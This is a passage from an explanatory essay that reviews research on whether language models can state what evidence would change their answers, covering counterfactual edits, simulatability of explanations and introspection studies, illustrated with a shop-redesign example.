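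One proposal claims that combining two mathematical techniques will "significantly improve convergence speed and stability" in an optimization problem. It compares the combination with one of the techniques alone and measures speed by the number of steps needed to reach a preset accuracy. A reader can infer that the claim would be refuted if the combination needed at least as many steps as the single technique. However, the proposal doesn't specify how large an improvement would count as significant.

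Vasu and colleagues then trained a small model on the outcomes of earlier runs to predict which of two proposals the agent would execute successfully. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent, close to chance, without this training. Whether a test can be run depends on who runs it and with what equipment, which a model may not know unless told. Predicting successful execution is also a more modest goal than carrying out tests designed to refute a hypothesis, as an agent cited in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) does.

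### Models that grade their own hypotheses

An easier method is to ask the model how testable its hypothesis is. *SciNets* (Dubey, 2026) describes a system that connects findings from different papers. The system prompts the model to write three "novel, testable" hypotheses and, in the same answer, to score each from 0 to 1 for testability. The model therefore grades how well it followed the instruction to make them testable. Dubey acknowledges that these scores are subjective and are not scientific validation.

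Such a score has at least two problems. A model that overlooked a missing measurement while writing the hypothesis will probably overlook it again while grading. And a score of 0.9 has no clear meaning until someone compares many scores with what happened when people tried to run the tests, as Vasu and colleagues did for their trained model. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids the first problem by having a different model do the scoring. But the second model may miss the same things, and the 12 models in Ho and colleagues' study mostly erred in the same direction, toward approval. *Mechanist* also defines testability more fully, as a specific, falsifiable prediction that a feasible experiment with measurable outcomes can examine.

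A second model can help the shop owner more by describing the records or experiment that would show whether the condition is met than by giving the condition a score. The owner can check that description. If the model names a report that the shop's software does not produce, the condition is not testable in that shop, regardless of its score.

### A vague, a convenient and a decisive condition

Suppose orders held up in the four countries that kept the old checkout page, so the owner is 88 percent confident that the redesign caused most of the fall in the other six. The model now claims, more specifically, that the new page lost orders mainly because it hides the delivery charge until the last step. The owner assigns a probability of 50 percent to this claim, 38 percent to some other fault in the page, and 12 percent to causes unrelated to the page.

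Here are three ways the model could complete "I would be wrong if", with invented but plausible probabilities:

| Condition | Chance of being met if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence in the claim if met | Confidence if not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vague:* customers don't really mind when they see the charge | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| *Convenient:* orders don't recover within a month of bringing back the old page | 10% | 27% | 27% | 55% |
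| *Decisive:* showing the charge on the first step to a random half of visitors raises their orders by less than 7 percent | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The vague condition sounds relevant, but the owner cannot tell what would meet it. If a survey found that 40 percent of customers disliked the late charge, the model could take that to mean that customers mind the charge or that they don't.

The shop could easily test the convenient condition by restoring the old page and counting orders. But restoring the page removes the late charge along with every other fault in the new design, so orders would also recover if the real problem was slow loading. A recovery therefore raises confidence that the delivery charge was to blame from 50 to only 55 percent. The condition tests the broader claim that something about the page was to blame.

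The decisive condition changes only what the claim is about. All visitors see the new page and a random half see the charge early, so a strike or a slow month affects both halves equally. The figure of 7 percent comes from the word "mainly", which means more than half. If orders fell from 100 to 88, recovering half of the loss means rising to 94, an increase of about 7 percent. With about 850 orders in each half, the chance of a misleading result is roughly 10 percent or less if the late charge explains either all of the loss or none of it.

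All three conditions would pass a check that the field isn't empty. An owner who is losing money every day may still sensibly start with the convenient test, because bringing back the old page could restore sales whatever the fault was. The designers would then have to run the other test to find out what to fix.

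## Do models know what would change their answers?

Suppose the designers run the decisive test, and showing the delivery charge early raises orders by only 3 percent. This result meets the model's stated condition for refuting its claim, but the model may not give up the claim. No published study seems to have asked a model what evidence would change its answer and then supplied it.

The biology experiments by Igoe and colleagues come fairly close to testing whether models know what would change their answers, because each model chose which experimental result to see next. But the models did not have to say which outcome would make them drop the hypothesis. The researchers scored each choice by how much the result reduced the uncertainty of a separate model they had trained, so a choice could score well even if the result would not have changed the answer of the model that made it.

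Most of the closest evidence comes from asking models to edit a question. For example, a researcher asks a model to classify a house as cheap or expensive, then to change the description so that the model would have given the other answer. The changed description is a self-generated counterfactual. The researcher can easily check it by giving it to the same model in a new chat to see whether its answer changes.

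### Where the answer flips

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used three tasks. In one, a model read the floor area of a US house and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and judged whether it cost more than $1.5 million. In the others, it judged from age and education whether a person earned over $50,000, or from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible descriptions, and the researchers collected the model's answer to every one, so they knew exactly where its answers changed, which they call its decision boundary. The test compares the model's edits only with its own answers, so its judgments of house prices don't need to be accurate.

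The researchers scored each edit for validity and minimality. An edit is valid if the model gives the other answer when it reads the edited description in a new chat. Minimality depends on how far the edit moved. For a description with p features, the distance between the original z and the edited version z′ is

d(z, z′) = (1/p) × Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (largest value of feature k − smallest value of feature k),

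which runs from 0 for identical descriptions to 1 for opposite extremes. The excess distance is the distance the model moved minus the distance to the nearest description that would have flipped its answer.

Suppose a model labels as cheap a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor, and the nearest house it labels expensive differs only in having 5,000 square feet, a distance of 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.73. That edit is valid, but its excess distance is about 0.67.

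Mayne and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They first asked for any edit that would flip the answer, and separately for the smallest one, with an explanation of how they would measure distance. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Task | Validity, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Validity, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
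|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could choose any edit, their edits nearly always flipped their answers but were much larger than necessary. To make a house expensive, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46 percent of the time. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually proposed one too small to change the answer. Their edits were exactly the minimum size 15 percent of the time on average, compared with 3 percent when they could choose any edit, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

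The low excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the average covers only valid edits. Small edits succeed mostly when the original house was already close to the boundary, so they can't overshoot by much. The trade-off also persisted when the researchers tried twenty wordings of each request and three other measures of distance on one of the models. None produced edits that were both valid and minimal.

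### Safe edits and ritual conditions

An edit to the largest house in the data does little to help someone understand the model, because anyone would guess that the model calls such a house expensive. Refutation conditions can be uninformative in the same way. A model might write that it would withdraw its claim about the redesign if sales in the other four countries had fallen by 60 percent. It probably would, but the owner already expected that and still can't tell what the model would do if sales there had fallen by 9 percent, which is much more likely. The condition is testable and relevant to the claim, but it is a ritual condition because it doesn't help the owner predict the model's behavior.

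The comparison with edits has a limit, though, because a refutation condition should count strongly against the claim. Evidence that only just changes a model's answer leaves the question almost undecided. An answer to "what would prove you wrong?" should therefore go somewhat past that point, so the large edits alone would not be a serious failing.

The results for the smallest edits are worse, because most of these edits did not change the model's answer. A condition like that would mislead the owner. If the model's stated condition is that a 3 percent fall in the other four countries would be enough to change its claim, but the claim stays the same after a 5 percent fall, the owner would have predicted the model's response better without asking for a condition.

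### Asking the model to predict itself

The models might have failed for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, such as having answers too unstable to have a definite boundary. To check this, Mayne and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings. Its answers varied only within a narrow band, and 91 percent of its failed edits failed under all 50 wordings. The models might also have been unable to work out which edit was smaller. Some struggled with this, but in a separate test o3 picked the nearest of four houses every time, and its smallest edits to houses still failed 60 percent of the time.

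The researchers then read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning about house prices. The reasoning compared the sizes of possible edits and discussed what houses cost, as if someone else were going to judge the result. It never addressed whether the model itself would call the edited house expensive.

The researchers then told the model to propose an edit, imagine reading the edited description in a new chat, predict its own answer, and adjust the edit accordingly. It had to consider at least five edits and choose the smallest that it expected to work. The prompt also warned that another instance of the model would judge the result. DeepSeek-R1 followed the steps and wrote explicit predictions about itself. In one case it considered reducing a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet, and predicted from its "internal model" that this would bring the price below $1.5 million. Many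 of its predictions were wrong. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the average excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033.

This result comes from one older model on one task, and training may work where the prompt did not. Still, it gives reason to doubt that adding "think carefully about what would really change your mind" to a prompt will improve refutation conditions, since a model can try to predict its own behavior without becoming more accurate.

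### Film reviews and jelly beans

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had already tested seven open models on more varied tasks. With short film reviews, six of the seven flipped their verdict at least 84 percent of the time when they read their own edited review in a new chat. But on the researchers' measure, the valid edits changed between 42 and 80 percent of the text on average, depending on the model. Edits that large make a verdict easier to flip, since any model will call a review positive if it is glowing enough.

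On school mathematics problems, a model can't reach the target answer just by making a bigger change, because the target is a single number. In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem in a new chat, it answered 26. Validity on these problems ranged from 0 to 13 percent across the seven models. Part of that failure is bad arithmetic, so a model could fail this test even if it knew its own habits perfectly.

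The researchers also repeated the test in the original chat, where the model could see its first answer and the request for an edit. Validity on the mathematics problems rose to between 17 and 86 percent, with one Mistral model going from 0 to 86. The edited problems were the same, so the rise did not come from better editing. The most likely explanation is that the models repeated the target number, which appeared in the chat.

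But on a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, validity fell for five of the seven models when the earlier exchange was visible. Either way, a check in the same chat doesn't show what the model would do elsewhere, which is another reason to test refutation conditions in new chats.

### Explanations that help an observer

A model that can't identify which changes to an input would change its answer may still produce useful explanations of how it decides. Studies of counterfactual simulatability test whether an observer can use such explanations to predict the model's answers to other inputs.

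*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author with the study of decision boundaries, found that a model's explanations do help other models predict its answers to similar cases. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most from real datasets about people such as patients, employees and bank customers. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in one or two features. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

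Raw improvement is a poor measure, because an observer who is already right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 points. The researchers therefore divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A score of 1 means the explanations made the observers' predictions perfect, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.5 percent of the time without explanations and 82.1 percent with them. This improvement was 9.6 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, a gain of 35 percent. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 percent for the smallest model to 37 percent.

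No explanation could have brought the gain to 100 percent, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For two of the models, the researchers estimated the gain for an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. This maximum was 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for the other. With the models' explanations, the gain was about 35 percent for both, less than half of what was possible.

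The averages also include some explanations that were worse than none. Between 6 and 15 percent of the time, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected it to let the car continue again. The average gain on these moral dilemmas was only 6 percent, compared with 43 percent on a diabetes dataset, and for one Gemma model the gain on the dilemmas was minus 30 percent.

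### Whose explanation it is

An explanation might help the observers only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease or salaries that any competent model could have written. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, and the drop ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5.

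In one example, a model's own explanation helped observers predict its answer to a related case better than another model's explanation did. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior post, age and education. GPT-5.2 predicted that a second employee, who had more education and had been there longer, would stay. All five observers predicted this answer when they read GPT-5.2's explanation, and none did when they read Claude's.

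The researchers see the difference as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide. The difference is consistent but small. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with explanations from other models, which is almost nine tenths as large. The model's own explanations led to about one more correct prediction in a hundred than the other models' explanations did.

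Any explanation helps partly by correcting the observers' tendency to predict that a change in the description would change the answer when it didn't. The rate of this error ranged from 17 to 39 percent across the five observers without an explanation, and from 12 to 20 percent with one. Observers who make this error less often have less to gain from an explanation. The two most accurate observers improved by about 5 points, and the other three by 11 or 12.

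### People, judges and kinds of explanation

The observers in these experiments were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people. The participants read a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Yet average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

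Model judges seemed to benefit far more in the same study. A weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one about 15. Some of this gain may come from the scoring. On one set of questions, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time without explanations. This is worse than chance, probably because the judge could decline to predict and each refusal counted as an error. An explanation that only encouraged it to guess would then have raised its score. The judge also agreed with the human participants on only about 60 percent of predictions, so its gains are not a reliable estimate of theirs.

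The participants' comments help explain why they gained so little. Explanations were useful when they included a rule that also covered the changed question, but much less useful when the change affected a condition they had not mentioned. According to one explanation, a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". When the new question changed one of the conditions, the participant could not tell whether GPT-4 would still agree. A good refutation condition would name the change that matters, which an explanation of why a model gave an answer often leaves out.

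The kind of explanation can also matter, but the results differ on which kind helps more. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about a Wikipedia passage, and a judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the judge's exact-match rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written afterwards. In the experiment with GPT-4, the two kinds helped about equally. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' final explanations were more useful to observers than their raw reasoning, which was five times as long.

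Step-by-step reasoning may help the judge so much partly because it reveals facts from the passage. The judge's prompt, as Hong and Roth print it, contains both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. In one example, the judge had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, the judge guessed 1890. The reasoning mentioned that the passage contains no such office, and with it the judge correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. The judge learned this fact about the passage from the reasoning, but it may not have learned anything about the model.

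Two other results fit this reading. For one of the models, even a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised exact matches by 4.5 points. That model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. Hong and Roth accept that most of the benefit is information about the task, but argue that some of it is specific to the model. They point out that step-by-step reasoning was also the only kind of explanation that consistently helped when they trained a small model to imitate the larger ones.

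### How both findings can be true

The two studies led by Mayne found that models can't say what would flip their answers, but that their explanations help others predict those answers. These results could both hold for a single model, because predicting most answers is much easier than finding the exact point where they change. However, the studies tested different models, and nobody seems to have repeated the boundary test on the newer ones.

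In a simplified version of the house task, only floor area matters, and sizes run from 500 to 10,000 square feet in steps of 500. Suppose the model calls a house expensive from 6,000 square feet upward, but its explanation suggests that the cutoff is 5,000. An observer who relies on the explanation will mispredict the model's answers for houses of 5,000 and 5,500 square feet and correctly predict them for the other 18 sizes, or 90 percent. Suppose someone then asks the model for the smallest enlargement that would make a 3,000-square-foot house expensive. If the model relies on the same mistaken cutoff, it will propose 5,000 square feet, and the edit will fail. The same error will occur for every house below 5,000 square feet, even though the explanation correctly predicts 90 percent of the model's answers.

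Most pairs of cases in a dataset don't lie on either side of a narrow gap like this one, so an explanation that names the right feature and the right direction is enough to predict most answers. When a model states a refutation condition, it may therefore be more reliable about what kind of evidence would change its conclusion than about how much evidence that would take. An owner can reasonably look at the other four countries on the basis of the model's answer, but should be more skeptical that a fall of 6 percent there is the threshold for changing the model's conclusion.

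Explanations also help less the more the second case differs from the first. When Mayne and colleagues let the two cases differ in up to five features, the gain shrank steadily as the number of differences grew. They tested only one model this way, Qwen3-32B, but the result is what one would expect, since an explanation of why one employee will leave is little help in predicting whether someone with a different job, salary, age and family will. New evidence can also make the question a model faces very different from the original one, especially when several findings arrive together.

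### From edits to evidence

An edit replaces a fact, while evidence usually adds to the facts already known. Jhang gives an example of such evidence. Someone sees wet ground and people with umbrellas, infers that it has rained, and then hears about a water-splashing festival nearby. The ground is still wet, but rain is now a less likely explanation. The obvious edits for changing the inference are drying the ground or removing the umbrellas. A model could identify those edits without identifying the festival as something that would also change its answer.

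The same is true of the shop. If the figures from the six countries had shown a rise in sales, the model would not say that the redesign caused a fall, so changing those figures is a valid edit. But the figures did show a fall, and nothing the owner later learns about the other four countries will change that. The owner needs to know what added information would change how the model interprets those same figures.

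Evidence also differs from an edit because a model can dispute it. When a description gives a house 10,000 square feet, the model takes the number as given. But if the owner reports that sales fell in the other four countries, the model can keep its claim by attributing the drop to a courier strike or disputing the records. None of the editing experiments gave the models an original claim to defend in this way, so a high validity score does not show that a model will retract a claim.

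Evidence also meets a model that already leans toward some answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a formula for how the two combine. Let q be the model's probabilities before the evidence and p its probabilities afterwards. If the evidence supports answer v, then for any other answer y

log [p(v) / p(y)] = (1 + a) × log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ,

where φ is the push that the evidence gives to v, and a measures how far the model inflates or discounts the preference it started with. The formula treats a as a constant for a given model and subject.

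Suppose a model starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the redesign over a price rise, and sees evidence that should multiply the odds of the price rise by 8. If a is 0, it ends at 2 to 1 for the price rise, as Bayes' rule requires. If a is 0.5, it first raises its odds for the redesign to 8 to 1, and the evidence brings it back to even odds. If a is −0.5, it first lowers its odds for the redesign to 2 to 1, and ends at 4 to 1 for the price rise. An editing test cannot detect these differences, because the model reads the edited question in a new chat, with no evidence to add to an earlier opinion.

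Some of the method would carry over, however. Researchers could open many new chats containing the redesign claim and add a figure for the fall in the other four countries, varying it from zero to 12 percent. The share of chats in which the model withdraws the claim should rise somewhere in that range. If the model had said that a 6 percent fall would be enough, its condition is valid when it usually withdraws the claim at 6 percent. The excess is the gap between 6 percent and the smallest fall at which it usually withdraws the claim.

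This would work for conditions that contain a number. It would be harder for a condition such as "if the server logs were incomplete", because gaps in the logs don't fall on a single scale. Researchers would first have to rank the possible findings by strength, and could then look for the weakest one that makes the model withdraw its claim.

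## Where a model's knowledge of itself comes from, and whether it can be trained

Suppose a model's stated threshold for withdrawing the redesign claim is a 6 percent fall in the other four countries, and in new chats it usually does withdraw the claim at about 6 percent. The stated threshold may have come from privileged access, meaning information about the model that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Or it may have come only from knowledge of how analysts and chatbots generally treat such evidence, which an outsider can have too.

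The difference between general knowledge and privileged access matters when a model has a quirk. A model that tends to disregard figures in tables could not learn this from general knowledge, but it might through privileged access. The difference also matters for training, because developers can teach one model general facts about another's habits, but not what only the other model can detect about itself.

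### Training a second model on the same facts

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, proposed a way to separate the two sources. They trained two models on records of the first one's behavior, then asked both new questions about the first model. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model does, it is presumably using something that the records don't contain.

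In a typical question, a model had to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if told to continue a list of animals. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8 percent of the time, and giving it more examples hardly helped.

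The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, yet its predictions about itself matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself, working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the requested letter. A model can hardly compose a whole film review this way before producing one word, which would explain why trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response or the sentiment of a review they would write.

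Their most relevant result for retraction conditions is that Llama learned something about when it changes its answers, but no more than GPT-4o learned about Llama. They trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were right 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's were right 76.5 percent.

### Finding odd behavior and editing the prompt

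Nobody needs to know the second letter of a chatbot's answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran the same comparison on behavior that models show in ordinary use. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

1. A target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
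2. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior in the answers and writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a single answer shows it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new answers to each version, and compares how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation program. One function in the program took two parameters, max and min, multiplied a random fraction by max, rounded down and added min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed that it returns 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

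Gemma had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. With the names "upper" and "lower", it still made the mistake 57 percent of the time. It was still wrong 73 percent of the time when a comment explained what the two numbers do.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The renaming claim is true. Another claim, that Gemma would stop making the error if it saw the function without the rest of the program, is false, because Gemma still made the error 93 percent of the time under that condition. False claims like this one are plausible, since the agent had thought each edit worth trying.

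An outside observer can judge many of these claims from the conversation alone. Given one true and one false claim about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 would rate the true one as more probable about 81 percent of the time. Its score did not improve when it was also given any of three tools that turn a model's internal activity into words or labeled features. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior. But the researchers examined one tool closely and found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6 percent of the true claims. So even an observer who can inspect a model's internal activity may not learn why the model did something, and the same could be true of the model itself.

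### What the training achieved

Karvonen and colleagues next trained two models to judge claims about themselves. Each model saw one of its own answers, followed by a claim, and had to reply yes or no. Qwen3-8B, a small model, trained on nearly 37,000 claims. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B trained on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had run on itself, so its improvement can't have come from copying a stronger investigator.

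Both models became much better at judging claims from new investigations, including some that used a different source of prompts. They ended up about as accurate as Opus 4.8, which had not been trained this way.

The models also improved on a task that the training had not included. They judged whether someone in an online post had behaved badly, after the user had added an opinion, and then said whether their verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said yes. Afterwards it said yes in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9 percent of those where it had not. The larger model still said yes too rarely, recognizing only 11 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

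The researchers found no sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples each time. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The training apparently taught the models how chatbots like them respond to edits, which is useful, but another model could learn it from the same data.

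### When the model has to name the edit itself

To state a refutation condition, a model has to come up with a test itself, which is harder than judging a test someone else proposes. Karvonen and colleagues also trained versions of both models to explain their behavior freely, using example reports that listed each cause, the edit that had demonstrated it, and the measured change. None of the other experiments came closer to training models to write refutation conditions.

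It went much less well. Five observer models, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, judged claims with and without the explanations. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. A strong observer already predicts well from the conversation, so trusting a bad explanation is more likely to make its predictions worse.

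The training format may be partly a cause. The reports quoted results from experiments that the agent had run. A model that imitates them will also quote results, even though it has run no experiments.

On the posts about people's behavior, the small model trained this way attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had affected the answer and in 82 percent of those where it had not. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, with rates of 61 and 31 percent.

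Karvonen and colleagues note that their measure may be too harsh, because an explanation of a long conversation can be right without covering the edit in question. That could explain why an explanation fails to help, but not why it makes a strong observer worse. They also note that Mayne and colleagues, whose explanations did help observers, used structured descriptions of people and simple decisions, while CHIVE looks for mistakes and oddities in open conversation. Most claims that a user would want to test arise in open conversation.

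### Where models have an advantage

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find privileged access, using the same two small models as Karvonen and colleagues. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained both models to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without it. Qwen3-8B's predictions exactly matched its own behavior 83.4 percent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of Qwen3-8B's behavior did so 58.1 percent of the time. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behavior correctly 8.9 percent of the time.

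| What the models had to predict | Model predicting itself | Outsider with the same training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts about Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% | Binder and colleagues |
| Short facts about GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% | Binder and colleagues |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B gives way to a hint or challenge | 74.5% | 76.5% | Binder and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B's answer without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | Li and colleagues |
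| Qwen3-8B's output after a change to its internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Whether an edit changes a small model's behavior in conversation | no advantage | no disadvantage | Karvonen and colleagues |

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a problem for all such comparisons. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and might predict itself better for that reason alone. The researchers asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Some of the models differed only in the random seed used for training. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to the other models would predict.

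One of Li and colleagues' own results fits this objection. When models learned to describe what internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to, two closely related models did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while a much larger Llama did slightly worse. If a similar model can do it as well, the advantage comes from being built alike. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that also covers successes, reports a finding that models predict the randomness setting of their own output no better than that of other models' output.

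Another kind of experiment needs no outsider. Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so the explanations it learns from describe a version that no longer exists. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, limited this drift by minimizing

error on the old explanations + λ × change in ordinary behavior,

where λ sets how strongly the training penalizes change. Some drift remained. When a model's old and new behavior differed, its explanation matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time for questions with hints, 82 percent for moral judgments and 63 percent for refusals of requests. The training examples contained nothing about the new behavior, so the model can't have learned this from them. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behavior better.

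Guo and colleagues also altered the trained model's internal activity at many points. Changes that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty), which suggests that both rely on the same computation. But each of their models learned only one narrow task, and Karvonen and colleagues saw no benefit when they added a similar penalty to their own training.

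The results make some sense if self-simulation is the main source of the advantage. Models have a clear advantage when the answer is a single letter or word, which they can work out without writing it out. The advantage disappears for CHIVE's long answers, and Guo and colleagues got their weakest result on refusals, which they had to judge from free text. A model also withdraws a claim in a long reply, often after reasoning about evidence it did not have when it made the claim, so it is unlikely to have much privileged access to what would make it retract.

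### Reporting how much each consideration counts

A model might still know how heavily it weighs different kinds of evidence. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without revealing the weights, then asked the models in separate chats how much each attribute counted.

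The weights that the models reported correlated with the weights revealed by their choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can't explain these correlations, because the weights were random and the original models' guesses were close to useless. Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences the models already had by a similar amount.

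These correlations are encouraging, but correlation doesn't measure scale. If a model reported every weight at half its true size, the correlation would be the same. So reports that are accurate in this sense may not help a model state a threshold.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes, without any inspection of how they choose. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) followed this up in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* with Qwen3 models, whose internals are open to study. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices already followed the intended weights closely (0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about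 as well but did not learn to report accurately.

The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, where only one of each pair reported accurately. The accurate reporters used more of the same internal components for choosing and reporting, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the others. A check like this might one day help to tell whether a report is based on how the model actually chooses or is right by luck. The comparison also shows that a model can respond to evidence consistently long before it can say how.

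### What would count as introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that researchers have claimed too much about introspection. They say that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a second-order representation, meaning a representation of the model's own internal states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity gets too large could be very accurate without representing anything about the model's thinking.

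Singh and colleagues reexamined two well-known experiments. In the first, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal states. They found that a simple classifier predicted the labels just as well from the input text alone. In the second, models detected when researchers had inserted a concept into their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model toward the concept, and four open models often reported an insertion in those cases too. The models seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify it.

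The critique is less damaging to the training experiments. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, and object only that it involves no second-order representation. An accurate simulation would still be enough for someone who wants to know when a model will drop a claim. Singh and colleagues also credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input.

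Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models' self-knowledge through their choices rather than their self-reports. Models could answer a difficult question or pass it to a teammate, and the best strategy was to pass on the questions they would get wrong. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as question length, Ackerman found only a weak link between a model's choice and whether it knew the answer, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better, and none of those tested is recent.

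### How people compare

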